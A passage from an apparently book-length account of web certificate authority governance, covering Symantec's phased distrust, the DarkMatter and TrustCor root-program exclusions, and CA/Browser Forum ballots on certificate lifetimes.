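After each discovery, the CA also had to work out which of its other certificates were unsound. Mike Shaver pointed out in the .mobi discussion that a CA would need to know which WHOIS servers had been wrong at the time of each past check, not only which were wrong now. If a CA cannot tell good checks from bad ones, it may have to revoke all the certificates that relied on them, as DigiCert did within days of finding an error in its own domain checks in 2024.

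The Chrome Root Program has proposed, without a timetable, that proof of domain control be public and lasting, so that anyone could verify a CA's decision later. A method the Forum adopted in 2025 partly achieves this. The owner leaves a persistent DNS record naming the CA and her account there, and outsiders can look it up while it remains in place. Amir Omidi suggested in the .mobi discussion that every CA should also offer a public test service that performs the full check but signs with an untrusted key, so that researchers could look for bugs like SSL.com's without causing an incident.

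ZeroSSL's signature on the KLAYswap thieves' certificate was mathematically as valid as any other. Browsers that verified it could not tell that the evidence that the applicant controlled the domain had come from the thieves' own server. The check that gathers this evidence can take less than a second.

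## The phased removal of Symantec, 2015 to 2018

In 2017 Google and Mozilla decided to stop trusting Symantec, whose certificates then accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox. Symantec had let four foreign partners approve certificates with little supervision, and it could not vouch for the checks behind about 30,000 of them. Nobody had stolen its keys, as an intruder had in effect done at DigiNotar. The removal lasted until December 2018, and by then Symantec had sold its certificate business.

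### Too big to revoke

Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and sold certificates under the names VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust, Equifax and RapidSSL. Some of these were among the first CAs, so even very old devices recognised their roots. Mozilla's root store contained 20 Symantec roots in 2017.

Symantec's size depends on how it is measured. *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* gives its share of certificates in 2013 as 34%, the largest of any company. By mid-2017 Symantec and DigiCert together had less than 10%, mainly because Let's Encrypt had issued so many free certificates. But Symantec's customers included some of the busiest sites, so Firefox often encountered its certificates. Google warned that the 42% figure overstated the likely disruption, since a few heavily visited sites could account for much of it. Symantec put its share of the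 world's e-commerce transactions at more than 80% but did not explain how it calculated this.

*PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig, 2016) called such CAs "too big to be revoked", comparing them to banks that are too big to fail. Its example was a single GoDaddy key that had signed 26% of all valid certificates in March 2013. If someone had stolen that key, browser makers would have had to either accept the thief's certificates or cut users off from a quarter of secure websites.

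In a reply to Google's plans, Symantec (2017) also listed systems other than browsers that accepted only certificates from its roots, including set-top boxes, payment terminals, cash machines and mobile apps. A browser's root store has no direct effect on a payment terminal, but the terminal often connects to the same server as the bank's website. If the bank replaces the server's certificate with one that Chrome accepts, the terminal may stop working until somebody updates its software. Symantec said some customers had never documented these dependencies and would need months or even years just to plan a move.

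This was a real difficulty, but Symantec had partly caused it by letting closed systems and public websites share the same roots. Symantec now offered to separate them.

### The test certificates of 2015

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand prepared an Extended Validation certificate for google.com that Google had not ordered, and sent it to the public logs. CAs are supposed to verify an applicant's identity especially thoroughly for this type of certificate, and Chrome had required it to be logged since January. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the entry. The certificate was valid for one day and came from an internal test.

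Symantec investigated and reported 23 such test certificates, covering five organisations. Google's staff then found several more in the logs after "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec looked again and on 12 October announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

The largest of these numbers is the least alarming because it counts certificates for domains that did not exist, which had no visitors to attack. Until April 2014, the industry's rules had also allowed CAs to issue such certificates for tests. The certificates for real domains were false but probably harmless. Opera's *Misissued certificates*, written after Symantec told Opera about several for opera.com, repeats Symantec's assurance that the private keys never left its testing lab. However, Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*,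 a long public list of Symantec's failures, points out that the company's own staff could have accessed those keys.

Sleevi was more worried that Symantec had audited itself and still missed certificates that an outsider could find in minutes. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016. That date became important later because outsiders could inspect the certificates issued from then on, but not most of the earlier ones.

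### From 127 certificates to 30,000

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published a list of about 270 suspicious certificates he had found by searching the logs for words such as "test" and "example". Symantec's systems had issued 127 of them, all approved by its Korean partner CrossCert. CrossCert was a registration authority, like Comodo's Italian partner, and could check and approve its own orders.

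Symantec's software had flagged the orders as risky. In *Symantec Response T*, Medin (2017), who spoke for Symantec on Mozilla's public list, explained that CrossCert's managers had authorised their staff to override the flags to make test certificates. Symantec did not review such overrides and relied on yearly audits of its partners. The latest audit of CrossCert, for the year to June 2016, had found nothing wrong, but all 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016, so the audit could not have caught them. CrossCert had also saved money by leaving some of the intermediates it used out of the audit, and the auditor, Ernst & Young's Korean firm, had not mentioned the omission in its report.

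Symantec blocked CrossCert the same day and, the next day, revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid. If the flags and audits had failed at CrossCert, they might also have failed at Symantec's three other partners, which had the same powers. In April 2017, Symantec counted the active certificates that depended on each partner's checks. Mozilla described the weaknesses in Symantec's supervision of the partners.

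| Partner | Active certificates | Problem with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Certisign | 13,521 | Latest audit overdue |
| CrossCert | 10,603 | Incomplete audit, incomplete records of checks |
| Certsuperior | 4,430 | Badly trained staff, insecure network |
| Certisur | 2,935 | No audit against the Baseline Requirements |

These add up to 31,489, roughly the "at least 30,000" that Google published in March. Google described them all as mis-issued. In a reply reprinted in the blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, Symantec called this "exaggerated and misleading" and said the true number was 127.

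The two companies' figures differed because the 127 included only certificates with a known fault. Some of these named a domain that neither Symantec nor CrossCert controlled, while others had a misspelt domain or an organisation called "test". Nobody had shown that any of the rest of the 30,000 were false, and most probably belonged to the right owners, since even a partner that keeps bad records has mostly honest customers. But a certificate is supposed to be evidence that someone checked the owner, and Symantec could not show that anyone had done so for these certificates.

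Under the Baseline Requirements, CAs had to revoke any certificate they learned had been issued against the rules. Symantec refused to do so wholesale, arguing that revocation "should be reserved for cases where there are clear security risks". Sleevi asked which rule permitted this. Instead of mass revocation, Symantec rechecked CrossCert's certificates as if they were new orders, which seems a reasonable substitute. For the other three partners, it only reviewed the partners' own records. Such a review cannot expose a check that an employee recorded but never made, and Mozilla doubted that the records were reliable.

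Mozilla's list also covered older failures. Between 2009 and 2016, Symantec cross-signed a US government certificate system, parts of which nobody had audited, so browsers accepted that system's certificates. Symantec also gave the bank UniCredit its own intermediate certificate. UniCredit never produced an adequate audit, and it issued another certificate in October 2016 after Symantec had told it to stop.

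Mozilla's list is fair to Symantec. Mozilla included Symantec's answers, struck out two accusations for which it found too little evidence, and called one software bug not particularly severe. It also conceded that it had received audit reports that noted serious problems and had not objected at the time.

### Distrust by date, and WoSign's false dates

Browser makers could limit their trust in a CA by accepting the certificates it had issued before a chosen date and rejecting later ones. Mozilla did this to CNNIC in 2015, and in 2016 Mozilla and Google did the same to WoSign, a Chinese CA, and StartCom, an Israeli one.

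From 1 January 2016, CAs were no longer allowed to issue certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing algorithm that attackers might soon be able to defeat. WoSign continued to issue some and falsely dated them December 2015. It had also bought StartCom in 2015 without telling Mozilla, whose policy required CAs to disclose a change of ownership.

Mozilla and Google chose 21 October 2016 as the cut-off for new WoSign certificates. Under such a rule, a shop whose WoSign certificate is dated 1 October can keep using it until it expires, and only then has to find another CA. The harm to website owners is small, but WoSign loses its business almost at once because it can no longer sell a useful certificate.

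However, the browser reads the date from the certificate, which the CA writes. If WoSign had signed a certificate in November and dated it 1 October, the browser would have accepted it. WoSign had already backdated certificates this way to get around the SHA-1 ban, so Mozilla threatened to remove all of both companies' roots immediately if it found any more backdating. The threat was probably a strong deterrent, but it depended on somebody noticing the false dates.

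Szalachowski and colleagues had proposed a better source for the date earlier that year. Their scheme makes public logging compulsory and uses the log's timestamp, which a CA cannot backdate. If a thief copies a large CA's key and his first false certificate reaches the log on 12 March, the CA uses a second key, kept offline for this purpose, to declare its own certificate invalid from that date. Browsers still accept certificates logged before then. Chrome used log timestamps in this way against the CA Entrust in 2024.

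The scheme depends on someone recognising the first false certificate. If the thief starts with an obscure site and nobody notices for a month, the cut-off comes a month too late and his early certificates remain trusted.

The usual cut-off, which protects old certificates, would also have been of little use against Symantec, because its old certificates were the doubtful ones. Most of those issued before June 2016 had not been subject to the logging rule. Google and Mozilla therefore planned to reject the oldest certificates first. This made the removal much more disruptive than WoSign's, since owners could not wait for their certificates to expire.

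### The negotiations of 2017

Google published its first proposal on 23 March 2017. Chrome would cap the lifetime of the Symantec certificates it accepted, lowering the cap in steps from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. New certificates could last no more than nine months, so that Google could move everyone to another CA within that time if Symantec failed again. Chrome would also display Symantec's Extended Validation certificates as ordinary certificates for at least a year.

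Symantec called the announcement irresponsible and complained that Google had singled it out when several CAs had issued certificates on Ayer's list. The list did include certificates from other CAs, but no other CA had Symantec's record. According to iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures*, Symantec supported shorter certificate lifetimes if they applied to the whole industry.

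In late April, Symantec made a formal counterproposal. It offered outside audits of all its partners' certificates and of its own active Extended Validation certificates, and said it would recheck control of each domain after nine months instead of replacing the certificate. It also argued that the public debate left out the organisations with the most to lose, because banks and government agencies rarely let their staff discuss security on open mailing lists. This is a fair criticism of how Mozilla gathers opinion, but the customers' absence also meant that nobody could test what Symantec said on their behalf.

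Mozilla had agreed to wait while Symantec prepared the counterproposal. Gervase Markham, who handled the case at Mozilla, wrote that Mozilla had let WoSign propose a remedy and that it was reasonable to do the same for Symantec (Markham, 2017). The offer did not persuade the browser makers, because audits had already failed and more of them would not help much.

On 19 May Google proposed a different plan, and Markham accepted it as the basis for talks between Google, Mozilla and Symantec. Another CA would check applicants and sign certificates for Symantec's customers while Symantec built new systems from scratch. Customers could stay with Symantec, but browsers would rely on the other CA's work. Google wanted the arrangement running by 8 August.

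Symantec said that was impossible. Medin's *Symantec Update on SubCA Proposal* described the company's search for a partner in July. He said that checking applicants at Symantec's scale took hundreds of people working around the clock in many languages, and that other CAs would have to hire comparable numbers. Some of them offered to take only part of the volume. He asked for a start on 1 December, and for browsers to keep accepting the older certificates until 1 May 2018, or preferably February 2019. With the May date, more than 200,000 certificates would still need early replacement. David Ross, a regular on Mozilla's list, remarked that Symantec seemed to want to wait until all of them had expired.

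Google gave its final dates on 27 July, and Markham (2017) relayed them in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Google accepted 1 December as the date for the new arrangement. In April 2018, eight months later than Google had first intended, Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016. It would reject all the others in October 2018. Google had reviewed each planned release and ruled out those near the end of the year, when many companies forbid changes to their systems.

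Mozilla had wanted to reject the older certificates by 1 December 2017, and it could still have done so on its own. Alex Gaynor, who took part in the discussion, urged it to, arguing that four months was long enough to install a certificate and that CAs should not benefit from dragging out the process. J.C. Jones also wanted to move faster but thought that acting alone would achieve little, because Chrome's many users would remain exposed until April. Jones also expected that Mozilla would have to spend five months explaining why some sites worked in Chrome but not in Firefox. Mozilla agreed to match Google's timetable, as Rapid7 (2017) reported, so Google in effect set the date for both browsers.

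Within days Symantec named DigiCert as its partner and announced that it would sell DigiCert the whole certificate business instead of building new systems. In the announcement of the completed sale, which Gen Digital (formerly Symantec) still publishes, DigiCert promised to replace the affected certificates free of charge.

### Replacing the certificates

Google published instructions for website owners in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Anyone who had replaced an old certificate from Symantec's existing systems before December 2017 would have to replace it again before October 2018. The stages were as follows:

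| Date | Browser | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Chrome 62 | Warnings in the developer tools |
| January 2018 | Firefox 58 | Warnings in the developer tools |
| March 2018 | Chrome 65 | Rejects certificates that the old systems issued after 1 December 2017 |
| April 2018 | Chrome 66 | Rejects certificates from before 1 June 2016 |
| May 2018 | Firefox 60 | Rejects certificates from before 1 June 2016 |
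| October 2018 | Chrome 70 | Starts rejecting all that remain |
| December 2018 | Firefox 64 | Rejects all that remain |

Apple also withdrew trust from Symantec's roots. Google had noted in its first proposal that neither Apple nor Microsoft announced such changes in advance, so for most of 2017 website owners had only Chrome's and Firefox's dates to plan around.

Chrome continued to trust intermediates under Symantec's roots if they had proper audits and Symantec had never controlled their keys, as Google's *Symantec Certificates* explains. By April 2017, Google and Apple were the only outside companies left in Symantec's programme for such intermediates. The exemption was sound in principle, because Symantec's failures did not affect these keys. It also meant that Google, which was imposing the removal, did not have to replace its own certificates.

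In February 2018, during the transition, the British reseller Trustico was moving its customers away from Symantec's brands and asked DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 of their certificates. DigiCert wanted evidence that the keys were unsafe. Trustico's chief executive then sent DigiCert about 23,000 of the customers' private keys by email. This exposed the keys, so the Baseline Requirements gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the corresponding certificates.

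Trustico had the keys because it had generated them for customers on its website and kept copies. A CA can check a domain correctly and still certify a key that a third party holds. Neither Symantec's audits nor the public logs could have revealed the copies, since a certificate looks the same no matter who has its private key. The owners of those 23,000 certificates had a day to replace them, while Google's final schedule had given other Symantec customers at least eight months' notice.

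Most site owners met the first deadline. By Mozilla's measurements, the share of websites that would have failed in Firefox 60 fell from roughly 1% in early March 2018 to less than 0.15% just before the browser's release in May. Owners were slower to meet the second deadline. In July, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still used certificates that Firefox was due to reject in October. In October the figure was still well over 1%, or more than 10,000 sites, and Mozilla postponed its last step from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64.

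Google went ahead in stages. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 70 began rejecting Symantec certificates for a small percentage of users and extended the change to everyone over several weeks. An affected site showed a full-page error. Even a site with a new certificate could lose images or scripts if it loaded them from a server that still used an old one. The test version of Chrome 70 had already prompted many site owners to replace their certificates.

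These numbers support Gaynor more than Symantec. Site owners had known the October date for almost 15 months, and thousands did nothing until their sites were about to fail or had failed. A deadline in February 2019 would probably have had the same effect a few months later. Mozilla's delay did little harm, because Chrome was already forcing the remaining sites to change.

### Whether any authority can now be removed

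*New Directions* found that before 2017, Mozilla had never withdrawn trust from one of the ten largest CAs after an incident. Symantec's certificates secured a large share of connections, so its removal disproved the strong form of the too-big-to-revoke argument. CAs could no longer assume that browser makers would tolerate anything for fear of breaking the web.

But the circumstances were unusually favourable. No attacker was using Symantec's keys, so browser makers could accept the risk for another 21 months after Ayer's discovery, and Mozilla for 23. If someone had stolen a Symantec root key in 2015, browser makers would have faced the choice that Szalachowski and colleagues described, with no time to schedule the removal around the Christmas holidays. Browser makers removed DigiNotar, a small CA, in a week and Symantec in two years, but neither case suggests that they could remove a CA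 as large as Symantec in a week.

The removal also required a company that could take over Symantec's customers. Medin's account suggests that few CAs could have handled them, and DigiCert solved the problem by acquiring Symantec's staff and systems along with the contracts. The sale made the punishment easier to enforce because Symantec's shareholders received money for a business that browsers were about to make worthless. Such a sale might not be possible for a government-owned CA or one whose rivals are all much smaller.

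The plan also would not have worked as smoothly without Chrome. Jones's reasoning implies that Firefox could hardly have led the removal alone, and Google had written in its first proposal that people often blame the browser when only one rejects a CA.

The sale made the market for Extended Validation certificates more concentrated. *New Directions* attributed almost 55% of these certificates in 2017 to DigiCert and the Symantec brands it was buying. If DigiCert had failed in a similar way soon afterwards, finding another company to take over its customers would have been harder.

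## DarkMatter and TrustCor, excluded over ties to surveillance

Symantec lost its place in the root stores after years of documented failures, but Mozilla refused to trust DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), in July 2019 because journalists had reported that it hacked people for the UAE government. DarkMatter had passed two rounds of audits, and nobody had shown that it had certified an impostor or an eavesdropper. Browser makers later excluded another CA, TrustCor, after researchers linked it to a company whose code tracked phone users, though nobody had produced a false certificate in that case either.

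### An applicant that could already sign

In December 2017 DarkMatter asked Mozilla to add four roots, two in its own name and two for the UAE's national certificate system. DarkMatter could already issue certificates that browsers accepted, because the CA QuoVadis had signed intermediates for it and had handed over control of them that November. DigiCert later bought QuoVadis and inherited the arrangement, although DigiCert's own policy was to sign such intermediates only for browser makers.

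DarkMatter's first intermediate certificates, from 2016, could sign only for names ending in .ae, the UAE's domain. Their replacements had no such limit, because many organisations in the country used .com or .org addresses.

In January 2019 Reuters reported on Project Raven, a team of former American intelligence staff who hacked activists, journalists and rival governments for the UAE. The team had moved to DarkMatter in 2016. According to Feisty Duck's *DarkMatter from the United Arab Emirates Operates a Certificate Authority*, Claudio Guarnieri of Amnesty International then pointed out that DarkMatter was asking Mozilla to trust its root certificates. The EFF urged browser makers to refuse the roots and revoke the company's intermediate certificates, warning that other "cyber-mercenary" companies would otherwise follow.

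Wayne Thayer, who was responsible for Mozilla's CA policy, raised the question on Mozilla's public mailing list on 22 February. In *DarkMatter Concerns*, Thayer (2019) wrote that he knew of no direct evidence of misused certificates, but that the reports suggested misuse was likely.

Scott Rea, who ran DarkMatter's certificate business, answered that the company's work was "solely focused on defensive cyber security". He pointed out that its audits were clean and that it logged every website certificate. DarkMatter's general counsel, Benjamin Gabriel, said the articles relied on anonymous or self-interested sources and described events from before the company existed. He also objected that, while the discussion was still going on, Mozilla staff had told Reuters that misuse was likely. This complaint was reasonable, because the process was supposed to be open.

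### The missing bit

Seven minutes after Thayer's first message, Corey Bonnell reported a different problem, in the serial numbers of DarkMatter's certificates. Since September 2016, the Baseline Requirements had set a minimum of 64 random bits for each serial number. A CA signs a short digest of a certificate, so an attacker who could predict the certificate's full contents might prepare a second one with the same digest, and the CA's signature would be valid for both. Random bits in the serial number prevent this by making the contents unpredictable.

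DarkMatter's serial numbers were 64 bits long, but the first bit was always 0. Bonnell found this in the first 23 certificates he examined, which would happen by chance about once in 8.4 million (2^23) cases. He then checked 235 certificates from the public logs and found no exception.

The cause was the certificate format, in which the first bit of a number shows its sign. Serial numbers must be positive, so that bit must be 0, and a number stored in exactly 64 bits has only 63 that can vary:

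2^64 ≈ 18.4 billion billion possible values

2^63 ≈ 9.2 billion billion possible values

Rea replied that the software did draw 64 random bits and drew again if the result was negative. Matt Palmer, another participant, showed why this did not help. A CA that kept drawing until it got the number after its last one would also be drawing 64 random bits, but its serial numbers would be perfectly predictable. Unpredictability depends on how many values can pass the test, and DarkMatter's test rejected half of them.

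The practical danger was negligible. PrimeKey, which made the EJBCA software, considered this a compliance issue and not a security issue, since nobody knew of a suitable attack on the digest algorithm then in use. But the Baseline Requirements made no exception for harmless faults, so other CAs that used EJBCA with the same default serial number length also had to revoke and replace their certificates. Gabriel pointed out that Google was among them. DarkMatter moved to 128-bit serial numbers and had replaced its website certificates by 5 March.

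A rule covered serial numbers exactly, so CAs had to replace working certificates over a missing bit that endangered nobody. The main dispute was whether a CA's owner could also run a hacking business, which no rule addressed. Thayer later treated the serial numbers and a few other technical errors in DarkMatter's certificates as irrelevant to his decision.

### Whether to wait for proof

Matthew Hardeman, a software developer, made much of the case for DarkMatter on the list. He valued Mozilla's program because it published its rules and followed them, and he could not recall an applicant that it had refused on discretion alone. He added that news reports can be wrong, citing a disputed Bloomberg story about the computer maker Supermicro. He also doubted that refusing DarkMatter would achieve much, because a government that wanted a CA for spying could quietly buy a small, struggling one,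 while DarkMatter had at least applied under its own name.

Hardeman's hardest question was whether Mozilla treated CAs equally. The investment firm Francisco Partners had until recently owned both Sectigo, a CA, and NSO Group, an Israeli seller of phone spyware. Symantec had been a CA while it owned Blue Coat, which made equipment for intercepting encrypted traffic. Mozilla had not removed either CA over these ties. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also ran CAs, did business with the US Department of Defense.

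Ryan Sleevi replied that Sectigo and NSO Group were separate businesses with a common investor, and that Symantec had given assurances that Blue Coat could not access Symantec's keys. DarkMatter's certificate business was less separate from the rest of its group. Rea had said that it relied on the group's other units to defend its network.

Alex Gaynor argued that American intelligence agencies, unlike the UAE's, answer to the law and to elected leaders. Nick Lamb cited the US Senate's report on torture by American officials in reply, and said that Mozilla's users needed protection from both governments. Lamb was right that a root program should not rank countries. But an accusation that a company hacked journalists is a more specific concern than the company's location, and Gaynor could have made his argument without comparing the two governments.

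Some wanted Mozilla to refuse DarkMatter without waiting, because no test can reveal what a CA will do later. Gaynor said Mozilla therefore had to judge by other signs, such as honesty, and he thought DarkMatter was lying about its work. Sleevi added that DarkMatter's promise to log certificates would not protect Firefox users, because Firefox did not yet check the logs.

Kathleen Wilson had made the opposite choice about CNNIC, which applied to Mozilla in 2009. People warned her of credible reports that CNNIC took part in surveillance and supplied malware, but she approved it because nobody could show that it had broken Mozilla's policy. In 2015, Mozilla had to withdraw trust after the interception case involving CNNIC's Egyptian customer. Wilson now wrote that rigidly applying the policy had "left our users at risk".

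Suppose, purely for illustration, that one abuse of a CA would do 1,000 times as much harm as including it in the root store would do good. Refusing the CA is then the better choice whenever the chance of abuse exceeds 1 in 1,000. A criminal court would not convict on those odds, but a root program is deciding whom to rely on, and a refused applicant's customers can buy their certificates elsewhere.

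The same figures also show why the other side was alarmed. Few CAs with a government customer could prove that their risk was below 0.1%, so a program that applied this test evenly would have to remove many of them unless it also weighed the disruption from removal, which is much greater for a CA that millions of sites use. DarkMatter had issued so few certificates that Bonnell could list them all. Part of the unequal treatment was therefore defensible, although this reasoning puts new CAs at a disadvantage.

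### The decision and the appeal

Thayer announced on 9 July 2019 that he would block DarkMatter's six intermediates and recommend refusing its roots. He gave three main reasons:

- Four articles from reputable outlets made the allegations credible.
- One man, Faisal Al Bannai, owned both the security business and DigitalTrust, the company that was taking over the certificate business, so a new name and legal structure did not make the two independent.
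- Mozilla's policy told him to decide by the risk to typical users. Until 2018 it had told him to weigh benefits against risks.

The first reason, as he worded it, was the weakest. He described the articles as independent and published years apart, but two came from the same outlet, The Intercept, and three of the four had appeared since January.

Kathleen Wilson agreed with the decision and compared Mozilla to the guarantor of a large loan, who should be very sure of the borrower because he has no recourse if the borrower defaults. She wrote that she could have refused CNNIC if she had thought of it this way.

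Both left DarkMatter the option of selling certificates as a "managed" intermediate, with an established CA holding the keys and checking the domains. This was a sensible offer because it gave UAE customers a local supplier without letting DarkMatter sign anything.

DigitalTrust said it had learned of the decision from Reuters. It accused Mozilla of anti-UAE bias and of letting one media allegation outweigh 508 audit controls. It demanded that Mozilla either publish its new standard and apply it to every CA, or reverse the decision. The company complained that the UAE would have to depend on foreign CAs to protect its citizens.

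Google followed two weeks later. *DarkMatter CAs in Google Chrome and Android* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that both products would stop trusting the intermediates, but gave no date. Within two days Rea reported that Chrome was already rejecting his customers' sites, and asked why Google had given them no time to switch. Symantec's customers had received months of notice. Google's haste is hard to justify, since nobody claimed that an attack was under way and Mozilla had spent more than four months deliberating.

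Digital Trust's *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019) disputed Mozilla's decision on six grounds. The appeal went to Mozilla's committee of Firefox technical leaders, which rejected it in February 2020. Rescorla (2020), in *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal*, explained that the committee would overturn such a decision only if it was clearly wrong or the process had serious flaws.

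The company had argued that Mozilla had a conflict of interest because over 90% of Mozilla's revenue came from search engine providers, some of which also ran CAs. The committee found the link "tenuous at best", since free certificates were available and one more CA hardly threatened Google. It called audits "a floor, not a ceiling". On the central point, it wrote that a company that had hacked people would not necessarily issue false certificates, but that it was not implausible that it would. The committee declined to consider a claim under competition law.

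DarkMatter received limited due process. Thayer had published his reasons and DarkMatter could answer them, which was more than Google offered. But the reviewers belonged to the organisation whose decision they were reviewing, deferred to it on the facts, and ruled seven months after Chrome had cut off the customers.

### What came out later

In September 2021 three former members of Project Raven made a deal with American prosecutors to avoid trial. They admitted breaking hacking and export laws and agreed to pay about $1.69 million, as Schectman and Bing (2021) reported in *Ex-U.S. intel operatives admit hacking American networks for UAE*. They had used a tool called Karma, which could break into an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

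The U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), addressed to one of the three, Marc Baier, describes his work at DarkMatter from January 2016 to November 2019. He was the senior American in a group "principally dedicated" to breaking into computers and phones for UAE government agencies. The group collected data from thousands of targets around the world. Baier settled the State Department's charge without admitting it, but the letter draws mainly on facts he had accepted under oath in the deal with prosecutors.

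DarkMatter was therefore running a hacking operation in February 2019, when Rea told Mozilla's mailing list that the company had never done such work and never would. He may not have known about it, but that would hardly have reassured Mozilla, because it would mean the head of the certificate business could not vouch for what his own company did.

The later evidence supports Thayer's judgement that the reports were credible, but it does not show that DarkMatter ever misused a certificate or planned to. Karma suggests that DarkMatter had other ways to reach its targets, although a trusted signing key would also have let it impersonate any website.

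### TrustCor's hidden connections

DarkMatter's owner was known, but TrustCor had been in the CA business for more than seven years before outsiders raised questions about its connections. Reardon (2022) set out those questions in *concerns about Trustcor*, posted to Mozilla's mailing list on 8 November 2022.

Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, and his colleagues had found code in some phone apps that secretly tracked users, and Google had banned the code from its app store. The code came from Measurement Systems, a company in Panama whose website had once been registered to Vostrom Holdings. The researchers and Wall Street Journal journalists found that Vostrom did business as Packet Forensics, an American seller of interception equipment.

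Three things connected TrustCor to this group:

- Measurement Systems and TrustCor appeared to have identical owners.
- Vostrom had registered a web address that closely resembled TrustCor's.
- MsgSafe, TrustCor's encrypted email service, had contained a copy of Measurement Systems' tracking code, in a readable form that the maker had not disguised.

Reardon acknowledged that some of this might be coincidence. He had found no false certificate from TrustCor, but he could search only the public logs of website certificates. TrustCor could also certify email users and software publishers, and he knew of no comparable logs for those certificates. Finding none was therefore fairly reassuring about websites, but much less so about email and software.

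Mozilla asked TrustCor to explain by 22 November how the tracking code had got into MsgSafe and how the companies were related. TrustCor answered that it had run an "exemplary, fully-audited" CA and had once led a Forum group on network security. It later referred to the CA and MsgSafe together as "our company", which made it hard for TrustCor to deny responsibility for the tracking code as DarkMatter had tried to do with the hacking.

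Mozilla and Google both withdrew their trust in TrustCor. Chromium's *Certificate Blocklist* notes that Google timed its change to the release of Chrome 111, so TrustCor's customers had more warning than DarkMatter's.

There was less evidence of hostile intent than in DarkMatter's case, since no one had told a court that they hacked people for TrustCor. But TrustCor's exclusion is arguably easier to defend, because the company's own conduct was a problem regardless of who owned it. It sold private email and could not satisfactorily explain why the app contained a tracker.

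### Who has to prove what

Root programs now place the burden of proof on the CA. Under the policy that Rescorla quoted, Mozilla can remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason" and is "under no obligation to explain" a decision on admission. Google requires that a root's value to users exceed its risk. In 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from the CAs Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. It cited broken promises and a lack of measurable progress, according to The Stack's *Chrome to warn over certs from Taiwanese, Hungarian CAs* (2025), and did not need to show that either CA had caused harm.

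A CA under suspicion faces a heavier burden of proof, because it has to show that it will never misuse a key. DarkMatter could not have shown this, but it could have given up control of its keys, as Mozilla suggested, or found an owner with no stake in the hacking business.

A sale would not automatically have solved the problem. A CA must disclose a change of owner, which WoSign had failed to do with StartCom. Thayer also told DarkMatter that Mozilla would treat any attempt to return through an acquisition or a shell company as a violation of its decision.

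These rules depend on knowing who the owner is. Hardeman described how six companies in different countries could each hold 10% of a CA and all secretly act for one person, who would then control 60% of it. Even the CA's managers might not know. Jakob Bohm, another participant, suggested that auditors confirm who the ultimate owners are, as financial auditors often do. Sleevi wanted CAs to publish their ownership even though some would lie, because outsiders could then check a specific claim.

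An applicant that Mozilla had refused could also get around the rules by asking an existing CA to sign an intermediate certificate for it. QuoVadis had done this for DarkMatter before Mozilla reviewed the company. In 2019, more than 3,000 intermediate certificates chained to roots in Mozilla's store. Wilson said that the root CA kept the keys and checked the domains for most of them, and that Mozilla was working on closer review of those run by outside organizations.

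## How the CA/Browser Forum cut certificate lifetimes to 47 days

Each root program decides alone which CAs to trust, but the programs and the CAs write most of the detailed rules together in the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum's first rules let a website certificate last up to five years, and the limit will be 47 days from March 2029. In 2019 most of the CAs that voted rejected a limit of about 13 months, but Apple imposed it the next year.

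### Who votes, and what a vote does

The CA/Browser Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others", according to its *Bylaws*. Its voting members are either CAs or companies whose software checks certificates, mainly browser makers. Each organisation has one vote, and a company that belongs to both classes must choose one. Amazon votes as a CA, for example, and Google as a browser maker. Website owners have no vote, though anyone can read the public mailing list.

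A change to the Baseline Requirements goes through four steps:

1. A member proposes it, and two other members endorse it.
2. Members discuss it for at least seven days and then vote for seven.
3. It passes if it wins at least two-thirds of the CAs' votes and at least half plus one of the browser makers' votes. Abstentions count only towards the quorum, which is more than half the number of members that usually attend.
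4. Members then have 30 or 60 days to raise patent claims. If nobody does, the change takes effect.

If 30 CAs and four browser makers vote, 11 CAs can block a proposal, and so can two browser makers.

Auditors then check CAs against the new rule, because root programs require audits and the audit criteria draw on the Baseline Requirements. Mozilla's policy also adopts the Baseline Requirements by reference, so a ballot that passes binds every CA in Mozilla's program without a further decision.

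### The ballot that CAs rejected

In the 2000s, customers could buy certificates that lasted six or eight years, according to Sectigo. The Forum's first rules limited lifetimes to 60 months, and it later cut the limit to 39. In early 2017, only one CA, Let's Encrypt, supported a ballot to reduce the limit to one year. Among browser makers, Google and Mozilla voted for it, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 voted against it, and Apple abstained, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22*. Three weeks later the Forum passed *Ballot 193* (2017), a compromise that the CA Entrust had proposed, which set the limit at 825 days, or about 27 months.

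Google tried again in 2019, proposing a limit of about 13 months. This time all seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but CAs voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstaining (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). One of the 20 was DarkMatter, which Mozilla had refused to trust two months earlier.

Chris Bailey of Entrust explained his company's opposition to the change in *Ballot SC22* (Bailey, 2019). He reported that three CAs had surveyed their customers, and that 82% of the 3,850 organisations that replied were against it. At DigiCert and Entrust, at least 70% of those customers used no automation to replace certificates. Bailey also complained that the browser makers had offered no thorough analysis of the security benefit, and proposed a committee that would include website owners.

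The surveys are good evidence that the change was unpopular, but weaker evidence that it was wrong, because a site's visitors also bear the risk of a stolen key and nobody surveyed them. The change's supporters hardly disputed that it was unpopular. Tobias Josefowitz of Opera called it "vastly unpopular" with site operators in the same discussion, but doubted that surveys added much. Bailey's committee would at least have given website owners a formal role.

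### Apple imposes the limit

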